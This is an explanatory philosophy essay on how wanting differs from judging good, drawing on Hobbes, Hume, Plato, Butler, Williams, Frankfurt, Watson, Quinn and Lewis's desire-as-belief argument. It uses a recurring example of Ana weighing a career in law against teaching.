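# Reason, appetite and the good: informed desire, considered values and uncertainty about one's own preferences

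## How does wanting something differ from judging it good?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, which might be pleasure or friendship. Philosophers disagree about how far it depends on what she wants. Some hold that it consists entirely in getting what she wants. Others object that people often want things in haste or ignorance, and propose that a person's good is what she would endorse after thinking about it with the relevant facts. Others think that some things, such as health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them, even after long thought. The question also matters outside philosophy, because economists often measure well-being by what people choose, and engineers who build machines to act for people have to decide which of those people's wishes the machines should follow.

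### Hobbes on what people call good

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) tied goodness very closely to wanting. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions* (Standard Ebooks edition), he says that small motions, which he calls "endeavour", begin inside a person before he walks or speaks. Endeavour toward the thing that causes it is appetite or desire, and endeavour away from a thing is aversion. Hobbes writes that "whatsoever is the object of any man's appetite or desire" is what that man calls good, and that he calls the object of his aversion evil. For Hobbes, these words always refer back to the person who uses them. He holds that nothing is good "simply and absolutely" and that the nature of objects supplies no common rule, so people who need one have to get it from a sovereign or from an arbitrator they agree to obey.

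Strictly, this is a claim about how people use the word "good", but Hobbes gives no standard for the word beyond people's appetites. The University of Pittsburgh's *Hobbes Leviathan chaps. VI and XI* reasonably reads the passage as a rejection of Plato's view that there are objective standards of good and bad. The definition is attractive because it explains why people disagree so much about what is good, since their appetites differ, and why one man changes his mind so often, since his body is always changing. It also explains why someone who calls a thing good tends to pursue it.

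Temptation is a problem for the view that wanting something is the same as judging it good. A man who has resolved to stop drinking pours a glass and says he is making a mistake. He wants the drink and judges it bad. Hobbes discusses the most famous example of this objection, Medea, who kills her children to punish her husband. A Latin poet has her say that she sees and approves the better course but follows the worse. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a reply to Bishop John Bramhall, Hobbes answers that the saying, "as pretty as it is, is not true". He argues that Medea saw many reasons to hold back, but her last judgement before acting was that revenge outweighed them all. This fits his account of deliberation in *Leviathan*, in which appetites and aversions alternate until the person acts, and the *will* is the last of them.

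The problem with this answer is that it is hard to see what could count against it. If Hobbes identifies a person's last judgement by looking at what she did, nobody can act against her judgement, and he has ruled the case out by definition without explaining it. More usefully, he adds that the sense of a present good usually affects a person more directly than the foresight of a later evil. Hobbes could then say that the drinker is reporting first an appetite for the wine and then an aversion to its consequences, but this leaves out that the drinker ranks one above the other and acts on the one he ranks lower.

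Regret raises a different difficulty for Hobbes. In the *Elements of Law* he defines repentance as the passion of someone who comes to think that his action was "out of the way to the end they would attain". This is regret about means. It fits a man who worked for years to get rich because he wanted respect, and who found that riches brought him envy, but it doesn't fit a man who got the respect and now thinks it was never worth the years, because he thinks he had the wrong end. Hobbes can say that the man's desires have changed, so that he no longer calls good what he called good before, but the man would say that he was wrong before.

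Hobbes has more to offer on disappointment, which is closely related. A person who deliberates looks along a chain of consequences, and very few people can see to the end of it. If the good outweighs the evil as far as the person can see, Hobbes calls the whole chain "apparent" good. So a man can take a post that looks good and find that the work ruins his health. Hobbes has more difficulty explaining a person who gets exactly what she wanted, with no bad effects, and is still disappointed. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick had such cases in view in *Methods of Ethics* when he concluded that what we desire is, as such, only apparent good. Hobbes also defines happiness, or "felicity", as continual success in getting what one desires, so a woman who got one thing after another and was disappointed in each would count as happy. He might reply that desire always comes with some delight,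 as he says it does, but people can enjoy wanting a thing without enjoying having it.

Hobbes did not always hold to the simple definition in *Leviathan*. Gorham, in *Hobbes and evil*, points to a later work, *De Homine*, in which Hobbes divides good into real and apparent. On Gorham's reading, drinking poison is evil even for someone who desires it and calls it good, because self-preservation is a good for everyone. This is more sensible, but it reopens a question that the earlier definition had seemed to settle. Staying alive may be everyone's real good only because everyone wants it more than anything else, or it may be good whatever anyone wants. Gorham calls it an "objective good", which suggests the second explanation. But Hobbes says that a man shuns death by an impulse of nature like the one that moves a stone downward, and this fits the first at least as well.

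### Ana, who has not thought about it

Suppose Ana says she wants a career in law but spends her free evenings teaching. She has never thought hard about either.

Ana's *stated preference*, what she says she wants when asked, is law. Her *revealed preference*, what other people infer from her choices about what she wants, is teaching, which is what someone would conclude from her diary alone. Her *considered value* would be whatever she judged worth pursuing after informed reflection, which she has not yet done.

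The term *desire* covers a broad range of states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists wanting water, craving gin and having world conquest as one's goal, and philosophers dispute whether these are all the same state. Hobbes treats "desire" as the general name and "appetite" as nearly a synonym. It is more useful to reserve *appetite* for a desire that arises without any judgement that its object is good, such as thirst or a craving. Ana's wish for a legal career is probably not an appetite in this sense, since she would presumably say that law is a good career. Her teaching might have begun as something closer to an appetite, an inclination she followed without asking what was good about it.

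A *preference* ranks one option above another. Ana can desire both law and teaching without those desires settling which she prefers. A person can also prefer one of two things when she desires neither, as most people prefer a mild headache to a severe one. The options also need careful description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that a drinker may prefer drinking coffee to drinking tea, and a merchant may prefer stocking it, but nobody prefers coffee to tea as such. Ana's evenings show at most that she prefers teaching to other ways of spending an evening, not that she prefers it as a way of earning a living. She may want to practise law by day and go on teaching at night, in which case what she says she wants does not conflict with how she spends her evenings.

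Hobbes would have trusted the diary more than the words. In *Leviathan*, he argues that speech is not a certain sign of what people feel, because they can say such things whether they feel them or not. The best signs are a person's face, movements and actions, and the aims "which we otherwise know the man to have". If Ana spends her evenings teaching to improve her law school application, those evenings are evidence that she wants to pursue law, but an observer who did not already know her aims would take them as evidence that she prefers teaching.

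Many economists have gone further than Hobbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the "revealed preference theory" popular among them holds that preferences merely represent what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. It follows that anyone who must take one of two options has a preference between them. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that *explains* the choice, though revealed preference theory has recent defenders, at least within empirical economics. On the philosophers' view, Ana may have no preference yet between the two careers, even if a deadline forces her to pick one tomorrow. That seems the better description of her, and it also allows for the ordinary thought that she might pick wrongly by her own standards.

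Her having no preference yet could mean several things. She may already have a complete ranking that she hasn't recognized, and could find it by introspection or by noticing how she feels on the way home from a class. Or nothing in her may settle the matter, so that she could make up her mind either way without misreporting her preferences. Or the two careers may offer advantages that she can't measure on a common scale, and no amount of thought will rank them.

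### Ends, means and expected value

Ana may want to practice law for its own sake, because she likes arguing cases, or she may want the salary. Hobbes distinguishes good "as the end desired" from good as the means. A *final good* is good in itself, and an *instrumental good* is good for what it brings. If Ana wants to practice law only for the money, learning that junior lawyers in her town earn little would end her desire without changing her values. Many apparent changes in what people value are likewise only changes in their beliefs about how to get it.

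The dispute is about what is *good for a person*, in the sense of making that person's own life go better, which is distinct from other uses of "good". Giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Similarly, Ana's teaching may be admirable, and valuable to her pupils, without making her own life go better.

Most choices also carry risk, and for those decision theorists use *expected value*: the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ana puts a successful career in law at 10, a settled career in teaching at 6, and the dull office job she would otherwise fall back on at 2. She thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in law and a 90 per cent chance of finding a teaching post. Then:

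Law: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

Teaching: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6

Teaching comes out ahead, although law is the result Ana would like best. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed deriving the numbers from a person's attitude to gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Ana's 6 for teaching is halfway between her 2 for the office and her 10 for law, so she would have to be indifferent between teaching for certain and a coin toss between law and the office. Someone who has never thought hard about law or teaching would struggle to say whether she is. Even if she can answer, the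 calculation only works out what follows from her current values, and gives her no reason to think that law deserves the 10.

### Making a thing good and detecting that it is good

Suppose Ana now thinks it through. She spends some weeks in a law office, asks working teachers about the pay and the marking, and tries to imagine ten years of each job. She finds that she prefers teaching as a career. Most people would say she has discovered something about her own good, but they would disagree about what she has discovered, and that disagreement accounts for most of the dispute about reflection and the good.

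According to the plain desire theory, as the philosopher Wendell O'Brien explains the basic idea, something is good for a person simply because she desires it. On this view, if Ana really wanted law in the spring, law was good for her then, and teaching became good for her when her desire changed. She may have learned some facts about law offices, but she was not mistaken about what was good for her.

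*Subjectivism*, in the broad sense, is the view that a thing is good for a person because of her desires. The more popular versions replace her actual desires with those she would have under better conditions, such as full information and no errors of reasoning. This is called *idealisation*. A subjectivist of this kind can say that Ana was wrong in the spring, because her good was already what she would want if she knew enough, and she did not know enough. Yet her good still depends entirely on what she would want. Teaching is good for her *because* she would want it under those conditions, and if the same information had left her preferring law, law would have been good for her instead.

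An *objectivist* thinks that some things are good for a person regardless of what she desires or would desire. If teaching is good for Ana, it is good because of what it involves, such as using her knowledge or making friends, and reflection helps her notice this. Her considered preference is therefore evidence of what is good for her. It may be excellent evidence, because she now knows both kinds of work and knows herself, but she could think as carefully as anyone can, prefer law, and still be mistaken.

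For the subjectivist, Ana's reflection is like an election in which votes count only if the voters know the facts. The votes make a candidate the winner, and there is no further fact about who won that the voters might have missed. For the objectivist, her reflection is like a jury's verdict, which does not make the defendant guilty. Jurors can have all the evidence, reason correctly and still convict an innocent man.

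Objectivists need not prescribe the same life to everyone. In the passage Gorham cites, Hobbes says that good is relative to person, place and time, as different diets suit different constitutions. But a diet that suits Ana's constitution suits it whether or not she wants to eat it. So good can vary from person to person without depending on desire. An objectivist can agree that teaching is good for Ana and bad for her brother, and that Ana's enjoyment of teaching is part of what makes it good for her.

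Asking whether Ana found her preference or formed it doesn't settle the matter either. If she uncovered a liking for teaching that had been there for years, a subjectivist would still say that the liking makes teaching good for her. If she had no preference until she made up her mind in the law office, an objectivist would still say that teaching was good for her all along.

In Ana's case the two sides will usually give the same advice, since an objectivist who trusts her reflection will also tell her to teach. They disagree when she reflects and still chooses badly. The subjectivist then has to find a fact she missed or an error in her reasoning, because on his view nothing else could make the choice bad for her. The objectivist can say that she knew the facts, reasoned correctly and still wanted the wrong thing. Both assume that thinking can improve what she wants. David Hume, the eighteenth-century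 Scottish philosopher who held that reason only serves the passions, would have asked whether her weeks in the law office could have corrected anything except her beliefs about law offices.

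## Can reason criticise a desire, or only serve it?

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume attacks the view that reason and passion conflict in the human mind and that reason deserves to win. Mattey's commentary of the same title traces this view back at least as far as Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. Since reason often loses, anyone who holds the view has to explain what "deserves" means.

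### The authority of reason

In Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey for *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates argues that thirst as such is a desire for drink, not for good drink or a lot of it. So a thirsty man can want to drink without having judged that drinking would be good. But thirsty men often refuse to drink. Socrates holds that the same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways toward the same object at the same time. When an archer seems to push his bow away and pull it toward him at once, one hand pushes and the other pulls. Socrates concludes that the soul of a thirsty man who refuses to drink must also have two parts, one that urges him to drink and one that forbids it. He says that the forbidding arises from "the calculations of reason", and he calls the other part irrational and appetitive.

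This shows at most that the man has two sources of motivation. If he refuses because he fears illness, his fear is holding back his thirst, and he may have used reason only to learn that the well is foul. Plato himself describes a conflict in which reason seems to play little part. A man called Leontius notices some corpses at the place of execution and wants to look at them, but the idea disgusts him. He covers his head for a while, then runs up to the bodies and curses his eyes. Plato takes this as evidence for a third part of the soul, the part that gets angry, which usually sides with reason against appetite. But if anger can also oppose appetite, a thirsty man's refusal is not good evidence that reason in particular opposes his thirst.

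Plato has a better argument, based on what reason can consider. An appetite is directed only at its own object, while the rational part is wise and uses forethought for the whole soul, so he thinks it should rule. He understands self-mastery in the same way. He points out that the phrase is absurd if taken literally, because a man who is master of himself is also subject to himself. He takes it to mean that the naturally better part of the soul controls the worse. This does not explain why a part that takes more into account also has a right to be obeyed.

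The English clergyman Joseph Butler tried to answer that question in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He imagined an opponent who says that an animal acts according to its nature when it follows whichever instinct is strongest. The opponent concludes that human beings, who have conscience as well as instincts, also act according to their nature when they follow whichever of these is strongest, so the virtuous have no business blaming the greedy.

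Butler replies by comparing an animal that follows a bait into a trap and dies with a man who foresees the same certain ruin and rushes in anyway for a moment's pleasure. Both follow their strongest desire, but Butler thinks that only the animal acts according to its nature. The man's action cannot be unnatural merely because it goes against a part of his nature, the cool concern for his own interest that Butler calls self-love. Holding back would have gone against another part, his appetite, and nobody would call that unnatural. Nor can it be unnatural because it goes against his strongest motive, since he followed that motive. So self-love must be superior to appetite in some way other than strength. Butler compares this to the difference between power and authority in a state, where a usurper may have all the power and no right to govern. He ranks conscience above the appetites in the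 same way, and says that it would govern the world "had it strength, as it has right". He also thought that conscience and self-love always agree in the end, but Sidgwick, who learned a good deal from him, did not share this confidence.

Butler's distinction between strength and authority is an advance on Hobbes, who could not make sense of the man who pours a drink while calling it a mistake. Butler can say that the man's craving was stronger than his judgement but had no authority over it. He is less convincing on where authority comes from. He thinks that God gave people conscience to govern them, as he gave them eyes to see with. Readers who don't accept this have only his observation that nobody can form an idea of conscience without including judgement and direction in it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that conscience has the authority we attribute to it.

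Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Hume, argues in his *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind* (1788) that a creature without reason could not even think of some ends. One of these is what is good on the whole, by which he means whatever brings more good than ill once a person has considered all its discoverable connections and consequences. To form this idea, she has to remember her past, look ahead to her future, and compare pleasures and pains she isn't feeling. Animals and small children cannot do this, so they can only follow the desire of the moment. Reid thinks that an adult who has the idea also comes to care about what is good on the whole, and that this concern then has authority over her appetites. Reason therefore supplies some of her ends as well as the means to them.

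Reid's argument is stronger than Plato's because it does not need a struggle between parts of the soul. A woman who has never felt torn about anything can still ask whether what she wants is good for her on the whole, which a cat cannot do. But having the idea of something is different from caring about it, and Reid says only that human beings are made so that having the idea of their good on the whole leads them to care about it.

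### Hume's argument

Hume argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it affects what people do only when they already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much will pay his debt. The other kind deals with causes and effects. When a person expects pleasure or pain from an object, she feels drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever she thinks will bring the object about or follow from it. She uses reasoning to find out what these things are. But if she cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they are connected won't move her to act. Hume concludes that the impulse to act comes from her passions and that reason only directs it.

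Hume infers from this that reason cannot resist a passion either. He argues that only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back. If reason could produce that impulse, reason alone could also move a person to act, which he has just argued is impossible. He therefore says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

In a separate argument, Hume argues that only what can be false can be contrary to reason, and that a passion cannot be false. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is false if the world is different. A passion, he says, isn't a copy of anything. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty does, or his being more than five foot high.

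Hume accepts that people can call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, like fear of a burglar who isn't there, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve her end. Even then, strictly speaking, only the false judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. Someone may want a fruit because she thinks it delicious, but her longing stops once she is convinced that it isn't. Where there is no false judgement of either sort, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. In Hume's best-known example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. Hume says the same of preferring what one admits to be one's lesser good.

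The point about copies is the weakest part of this. Plato was surely right that thirst is thirst *for drink*, and Ana's desire to teach is likewise about teaching. A defender of Hume can reply that a desire still doesn't claim that the world is any particular way, so if Ana wants to teach and never gets the chance, she has been unlucky but has made no mistake. This is a good reply about the bare desire, but it doesn't cover the thought that often comes with it, that teaching is *worth doing*. If that thought can be false, reason can criticise it, and Hume gives no separate argument here that it can't be false.

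Hume's main argument depends on his definition of reason. He says that in practical matters reason "is nothing but the discovery of this connexion" between causes and effects, and the rest of the argument follows fairly quickly. Plato and Reid would not have accepted this definition, since they thought that reason also judges what is better and worse.

Hume needs to explain why reason so often seems to have beaten a passion, as when someone stays calm under an insult because she is thinking of her career. He says that some passions are calm, causing so little disturbance that people know them better by their effects than by how they feel. Reasoning also causes little disturbance, so people mistake these passions for reason. His examples are benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children, and "the general appetite to good, and aversion to evil, consider'd merely as such". On his account,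 what people call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

Hume's account of temptation is much better than Hobbes's, because Hume says outright that people often knowingly act against their interest. It is also hard to refute, perhaps too hard. If a cool-headed decision always shows that a calm passion was at work, no decision could count as a victory of reason, and observation cannot settle the matter. Hume's list of calm passions also brings him close to Reid. His "general appetite to good" closely resembles Reid's concern for what is good on the whole, and both men think that most people have it. They disagree about a man who lacks it, who fully understands that a pleasure will ruin him and does not mind. Reid thinks that something has gone wrong with him as a reasoning being. Hume thinks that he is very unusual but has made no error.

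### Gin and petrol

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher who took a broadly Humean view of reasons, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic. The man wants to drink what is in the glass in front of him because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Williams holds that he has no reason to drink it. Tubert (2016) explains in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that, on Williams's view, a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to doing it from her *motivational set*. This set includes her desires, projects, loyalties and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. Sound deliberation cannot rely on false beliefs, so it can lead from the man's wish for gin to a trip to the shop, but not to drinking from the glass.

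The petrol case makes the same point as Hume's fruit, and Hume could have accepted it. But Williams gives deliberation a larger role than the case suggests. He holds that wanting something, however badly, isn't enough to give a person a reason to pursue it. Deliberation, as he describes it in *Internal and External Reasons*, includes more than checking facts and finding means. A person who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would count as one. She may have to fit two projects into the same year, or decide which matters more to her. She may also imagine a thing vividly enough to start wanting it, or to stop. Ana did all of this during her weeks in the law office, so on Williams's account her reflection could have changed what she had reason to do.

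Williams does not concede that deliberation could give someone a reason that had no starting point in what she already cared about. Butler's man, rushing into the trap, has a reason to stop if he fears death or has plans for next week, as nearly everyone does. If he has neither, Williams would say that he may be foolish or mad but has no reason to stop. Tubert makes the limit clearer by separating motivated from unmotivated desires. Someone may want to catch the Number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach, and if the bus doesn't go there, she should stop wanting to catch it. But if she simply woke up wanting to be at the beach, Tubert says that nobody can rationally criticise that desire in the same way, because it does not depend on any other.

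### Wanting to want, and valuing

People do criticise their unmotivated desires. A smoker can have no false beliefs about cigarettes and still wish that he didn't crave them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made cases like this central to his account of what a person is. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire, because it is a desire about a desire.

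Frankfurt points out that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so that he can understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. He describes two addicts with the same physical craving. One wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him, and if he takes the drug, he can truly say that the craving moved him against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them prevails, and Frankfurt thinks he is therefore not fully a person.

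Gary Watson, another American philosopher, objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire, and Frankfurt has not said why it should have any special standing. The smoker's wish to be rid of his craving might come from vanity or from an advertisement. He might even be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring whether they prevail. Frankfurt could appeal to a third-order desire in favour of the second, but then the same question arises about that one. His answer was that a person can identify *decisively* with one of his first-order desires, so that further questions about higher orders do not arise. Watson found this arbitrary, and it is hard to disagree, because stopping does not show that one has stopped in the right place. Frankfurt himself says that people can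 form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought.

Watson returns to something like Plato's division. He distinguishes a person's *valuational system*, the considerations from which she judges what she should do, all things considered, from her *motivational system*, the considerations that actually move her. In one example, a squash player humiliated by a defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees no value in the injury, not even a little that good manners outweigh, so the impulse belongs only to his motivational system. His values have their standing because they are his answers to the question of what is worth doing, whatever order of desire they may also involve.

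Suppose Ana has decided to teach and must apply by Friday. Every evening she sits down to write the application but watches television instead, and she misses the deadline. She never thought television was the better use of her week. Hobbes would have to say that her last judgement each evening favoured it. Hume can say that a violent passion beat a calm one, though wanting to stay on the sofa is not very violent. Watson's description is closer to what Ana would say herself: she valued finishing the application but wanted to watch television, and she acted on what she wanted. It also explains why she has grounds to complain about how she spent the week. To convince Ana that she spent it well, a friend would have to change her mind about what was worth doing, and pointing out how strongly she had wanted to watch television would not do that.

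Someone who values a thing but feels no enthusiasm for it is a harder case. Suppose instead that reflection had convinced Ana that law would be the better life for her, and that she could defend this in detail but felt nothing at the prospect. She might still apply to law school. David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) discusses a case of this type. A philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, an old friend who is pleasant to work with, and Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. A member of the department reluctantly votes for Meane, believing that it would be good, all things considered, if he got the job. An opponent of Hume takes this to show that a belief can move a person against her desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, and come with enthusiasm and pleasure at the prospect, while others are cold, like the desire to hire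 the best candidate, and that cold desires can also move people. Cold desires are essentially what Hume called calm passions, and the description fits Ana if she applies without enthusiasm.

But she might also go on saying that law would be better, never look at a form, and feel no regret about it. Watson could say that her values no longer motivate her. After enough years of this, though, one would start to doubt that she *values* a legal career at all, and suspect that she has only accepted an argument for it. Watson later conceded the point in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), where he says that a person can judge a thing valuable and still, in an important sense, fail to value it. So holding a considered value seems to require some readiness to care about the thing as well as a judgement in its favour. This is awkward for both sides, because judgement isn't enough on its own and, as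 the squash player shows, neither is desire.

### The man who turns on radios

A Humean can accept Watson's distinction and still suspect that valuing is just a complicated way of wanting. Warren Quinn, an American moral philosopher, tried to show in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) that wanting by itself cannot make sense of what people do. He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, unless something more important prevents him. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to get rid of the silence, and he sees nothing good in the radio being on.

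Many philosophers define a desire by its function, as a state that, together with a person's beliefs, disposes them to act. By that definition, Quinn's man wants radios to be on. Quinn says that this state gives him no reason to turn one on, not even a weak one. He concludes that when an ordinary desire makes an action reasonable, it is because the person sees something good in what they want, such as pleasure or knowledge. If Quinn is right, reason can criticise basic desires, because the good the person sees may not be there.

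A defender of desire can answer that the man who turns on radios lacks most of what people mean by wanting. Someone who wants a thing usually enjoys the thought of getting it, keeps noticing chances to get it, and is disappointed when he fails. If the man had these feelings, so that he looked forward to a street full of radios and was miserable when a shop had locked them away, he would be much easier to understand, something like a collector. Quinn would say this is because there is now a good in view, the man's enjoyment. But the man enjoys turning on radios because he wants them on, and he didn't first judge that it was good, so the defender can fairly claim that it is his desire that makes him easier to understand.

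Thirst causes a problem for Quinn too. Babies get thirsty, presumably without judging that drinking is good. If their thirst still gives them a reason to drink, seeing the good in a thing can't be necessary for having a reason to pursue it. Quinn's best reply is that the reason lies in the relief, or in the body's need for water, and that thirst only draws attention to it. This is plausible for thirst, but less so for a liking for the colour green, which doesn't reflect a need and is hard to explain by anything good about green.

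The defender might also give up the claim that desires justify actions. Hume never made it, at least in this part of the *Treatise*. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong Humean theory of motivation on which desire is necessary for action, and Quinn's case doesn't count against that theory, because the man's odd state does explain why he reaches for the switch. But giving up the claim creates a problem for anyone who thinks that people's desires settle what is good for them. If the bare disposition gives the man no reason to turn on radios, it is hard to see how a world full of switched-on radios could make his life go better. The case is therefore a stronger objection to the plain desire theory of a person's good than to Hume. A subjectivist can reply that the man's good depends on what he would want after reflection, and that he would surely want to be cured.

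### Lewis on desire as belief

If wanting something involves seeing it as good, perhaps wanting is a sort of belief that the thing would be good. The more confident a person was that it would be good, the more she would want it. Reason would then have a great deal of authority over desire, since any evidence that corrected the belief would also correct the desire. Lewis tried to prove that desire cannot be a belief of this kind.

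Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out the view that Lewis attacked. For any proposition A, there is another proposition, A° (Lewis pronounces it "A-halo"), which one can naturally read as "A would be good". Let C be a rational person's degree of belief and V the strength of her desire, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the *desire-as-belief thesis* is:

V(A) = C(A°)

Lewis's original proof involves some difficult algebra, but he published a simpler one in 1996. Let A be the proposition that Ana takes a certain teaching post. She gives A a probability of 0.5, gives the proposition that taking the post would be good a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. Her degrees of belief are then as follows:

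| | Taking it would be good | Taking it would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the post | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ana does not take it | 0.3 | 0.2 |

According to the thesis, she desires to take the post to degree 0.6.

Now consider what should happen if she learns that she will take it. In the decision theory that Lewis uses, the value of A is an average of the values of the different ways in which A could come true, each weighted by its probability *given that A is true*. Learning A does not change any of those weights. So finding out that she will take the post shouldn't change how desirable taking it is. But once she has learned A, her belief that taking the post would be good is whatever it was before on the supposition that she takes it, written C(A°|A). If the thesis is true both before and after she learns A, these have to be equal:

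C(A°|A) = C(A°)

With Ana's numbers they are, since 0.3 divided by 0.5 is 0.6. But other evidence can easily make them unequal. Suppose a completely reliable friend tells her only this: "It is not true both that you will take the post and that taking it would be good." This removes the top left box of the table. The other three boxes add up to 0.7, so her belief that taking the post would be good is now 0.3 divided by 0.7, or about 0.43. But her belief that it would be good, supposing she takes it, is 0. So the thesis requires her to desire the post to degree 0.43 now, and to degree 0 as soon as she learns that she will take it, although learning this was supposed to make no difference. Since a rational person could receive evidence of this kind about almost anything, Lewis concludes that the thesis fails except in trivial cases.

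The friend's message is peculiar, but any evidence that links what will happen to what would be good has a similar effect. Hájek and Pettit also report that replacing exact equality with near-equality doesn't help, because the two sides can differ by a wide margin.

Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, made what seems the most natural reply, suggesting that the belief should be conditional, so that V(A) = C(A°|A). Ana's desire for the post then depends on how likely it is to be good *if she takes it*, which is surely what she should ask. Her desire starts at 0.6, falls to 0 when she hears from her friend, and stays at 0 if she then learns that she will take the post. This removes the contradiction, and the fall makes sense because her friend has in effect told her that if she takes the post it will be a bad choice.

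Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep Lewis's equation but question the kind of evidence he uses against it. They separate propositions about plain facts from propositions about what is valuable. If a person treats the two as independent, so that the probability of any complete combination of facts and values is the product of their separate probabilities, then learning plain facts never changes her beliefs about values. With some restrictions on the propositions it covers, the desire-as-belief thesis then continues to hold however many plain facts she learns. The friend's message isn't a plain fact, since it mixes what Ana will do with whether it would be good. When evidence does connect facts and values, Bradley and List see no reason to insist that learning A must leave the desire for A unchanged. In their example, people who are good at the high jump and poor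 at sprinting would prefer an idea of athletic excellence that favours jumpers, but might prefer one that favours sprinters if they learned that they were going to run a very fast hundred metres.

Either half of this reply could apply to someone like Ana. Her weeks in the law office taught her facts about hours and pay, which fit the independent case well enough. But she may also have learned, from watching a teacher, that patient work with one pupil is worth more than she had thought. In that case an experience of plain facts changed her view of what is valuable, and she needs the other half, in which a desire may change when she learns that its object will come about. A defender of considered values loses little by accepting this, since people sometimes find out what a thing is worth only when they have it.

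Hájek and Pettit offer a different way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. Lewis assumes that A° stays the same proposition while the person's beliefs change. But on some theories, what counts as good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging, so A° may become a different proposition as her mind changes, and his proof then fails. Lewis saw this possibility and thought it too easy to be interesting, because nothing would then entitle anyone to call A° the proposition that A is *objectively* good. That matters to an objectivist, but a subjectivist may not mind, because he already thinks that what is good for Ana depends on her. More recently, Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof is unsound and depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles, though he says that most of Lewis's critics have accepted it.

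The thesis also treats goodness as all or nothing, a simpler fault that has nothing to do with updating. Ana may be certain that a cup of tea would be good and only fairly confident that teaching would be, without wanting the tea more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, says that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. If Ana thinks that teaching is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, she should desire it to degree 6. Broome shows that this is consistent with decision theory, and *Desire Expectation Invariance* argues that a version of desire-as-belief with several levels of goodness can be vindicated on the same grounds.

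So Lewis refuted one exact and rather crude way of tying desire to judgements of the good. Better ones are available, but they don't settle the argument with Hume. Broome says that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his principle, and a Humean can do so by taking the 10 and the 2 to measure only how much Ana would basically want each outcome. Ana can learn by reasoning that the 10 is wrong only if the goodness of a life spent teaching depends on something other than how much she wants it.

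## Do natural human goods give reason something to judge by?

An old suggestion is that the goodness of a life spent teaching depends on what suits human beings, rather than on how much Ana wants it. Scurvy is bad for sailors whatever they think of it. Health, knowledge and friendship may likewise be good for people because of the kind of creature people are, and philosophers often call such things *natural goods*. If there are natural goods, we can use reason to judge a desire by asking whether its object is one of them or gets in the way of one.

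### A life fit for an oyster

Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925) tests whether pleasure or knowledge alone could be the whole of a person's good. Socrates and the young Protarchus agree that the good must be sufficient, so that anyone who has it needs nothing more, and that every intelligent being pursues it. Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to suppose that he has no mind. Without memory, he could not recall ever having enjoyed anything. Without true opinion, he could not think he was enjoying himself when he was, and without the power to calculate, he could not expect future pleasure. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus admits that he cannot choose it. Protarchus also rejects a life of perfect knowledge without any pleasure or pain,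 and says everyone would prefer a life that combines pleasure and thought.

Someone who thinks only pleasure is good might say Socrates cheated by removing some pleasures along with the mind, since people enjoy remembering and looking forward. But Socrates had offered the *greatest* pleasures. If Protarchus still hesitates, he seems to want to know about his life as well as enjoy it.

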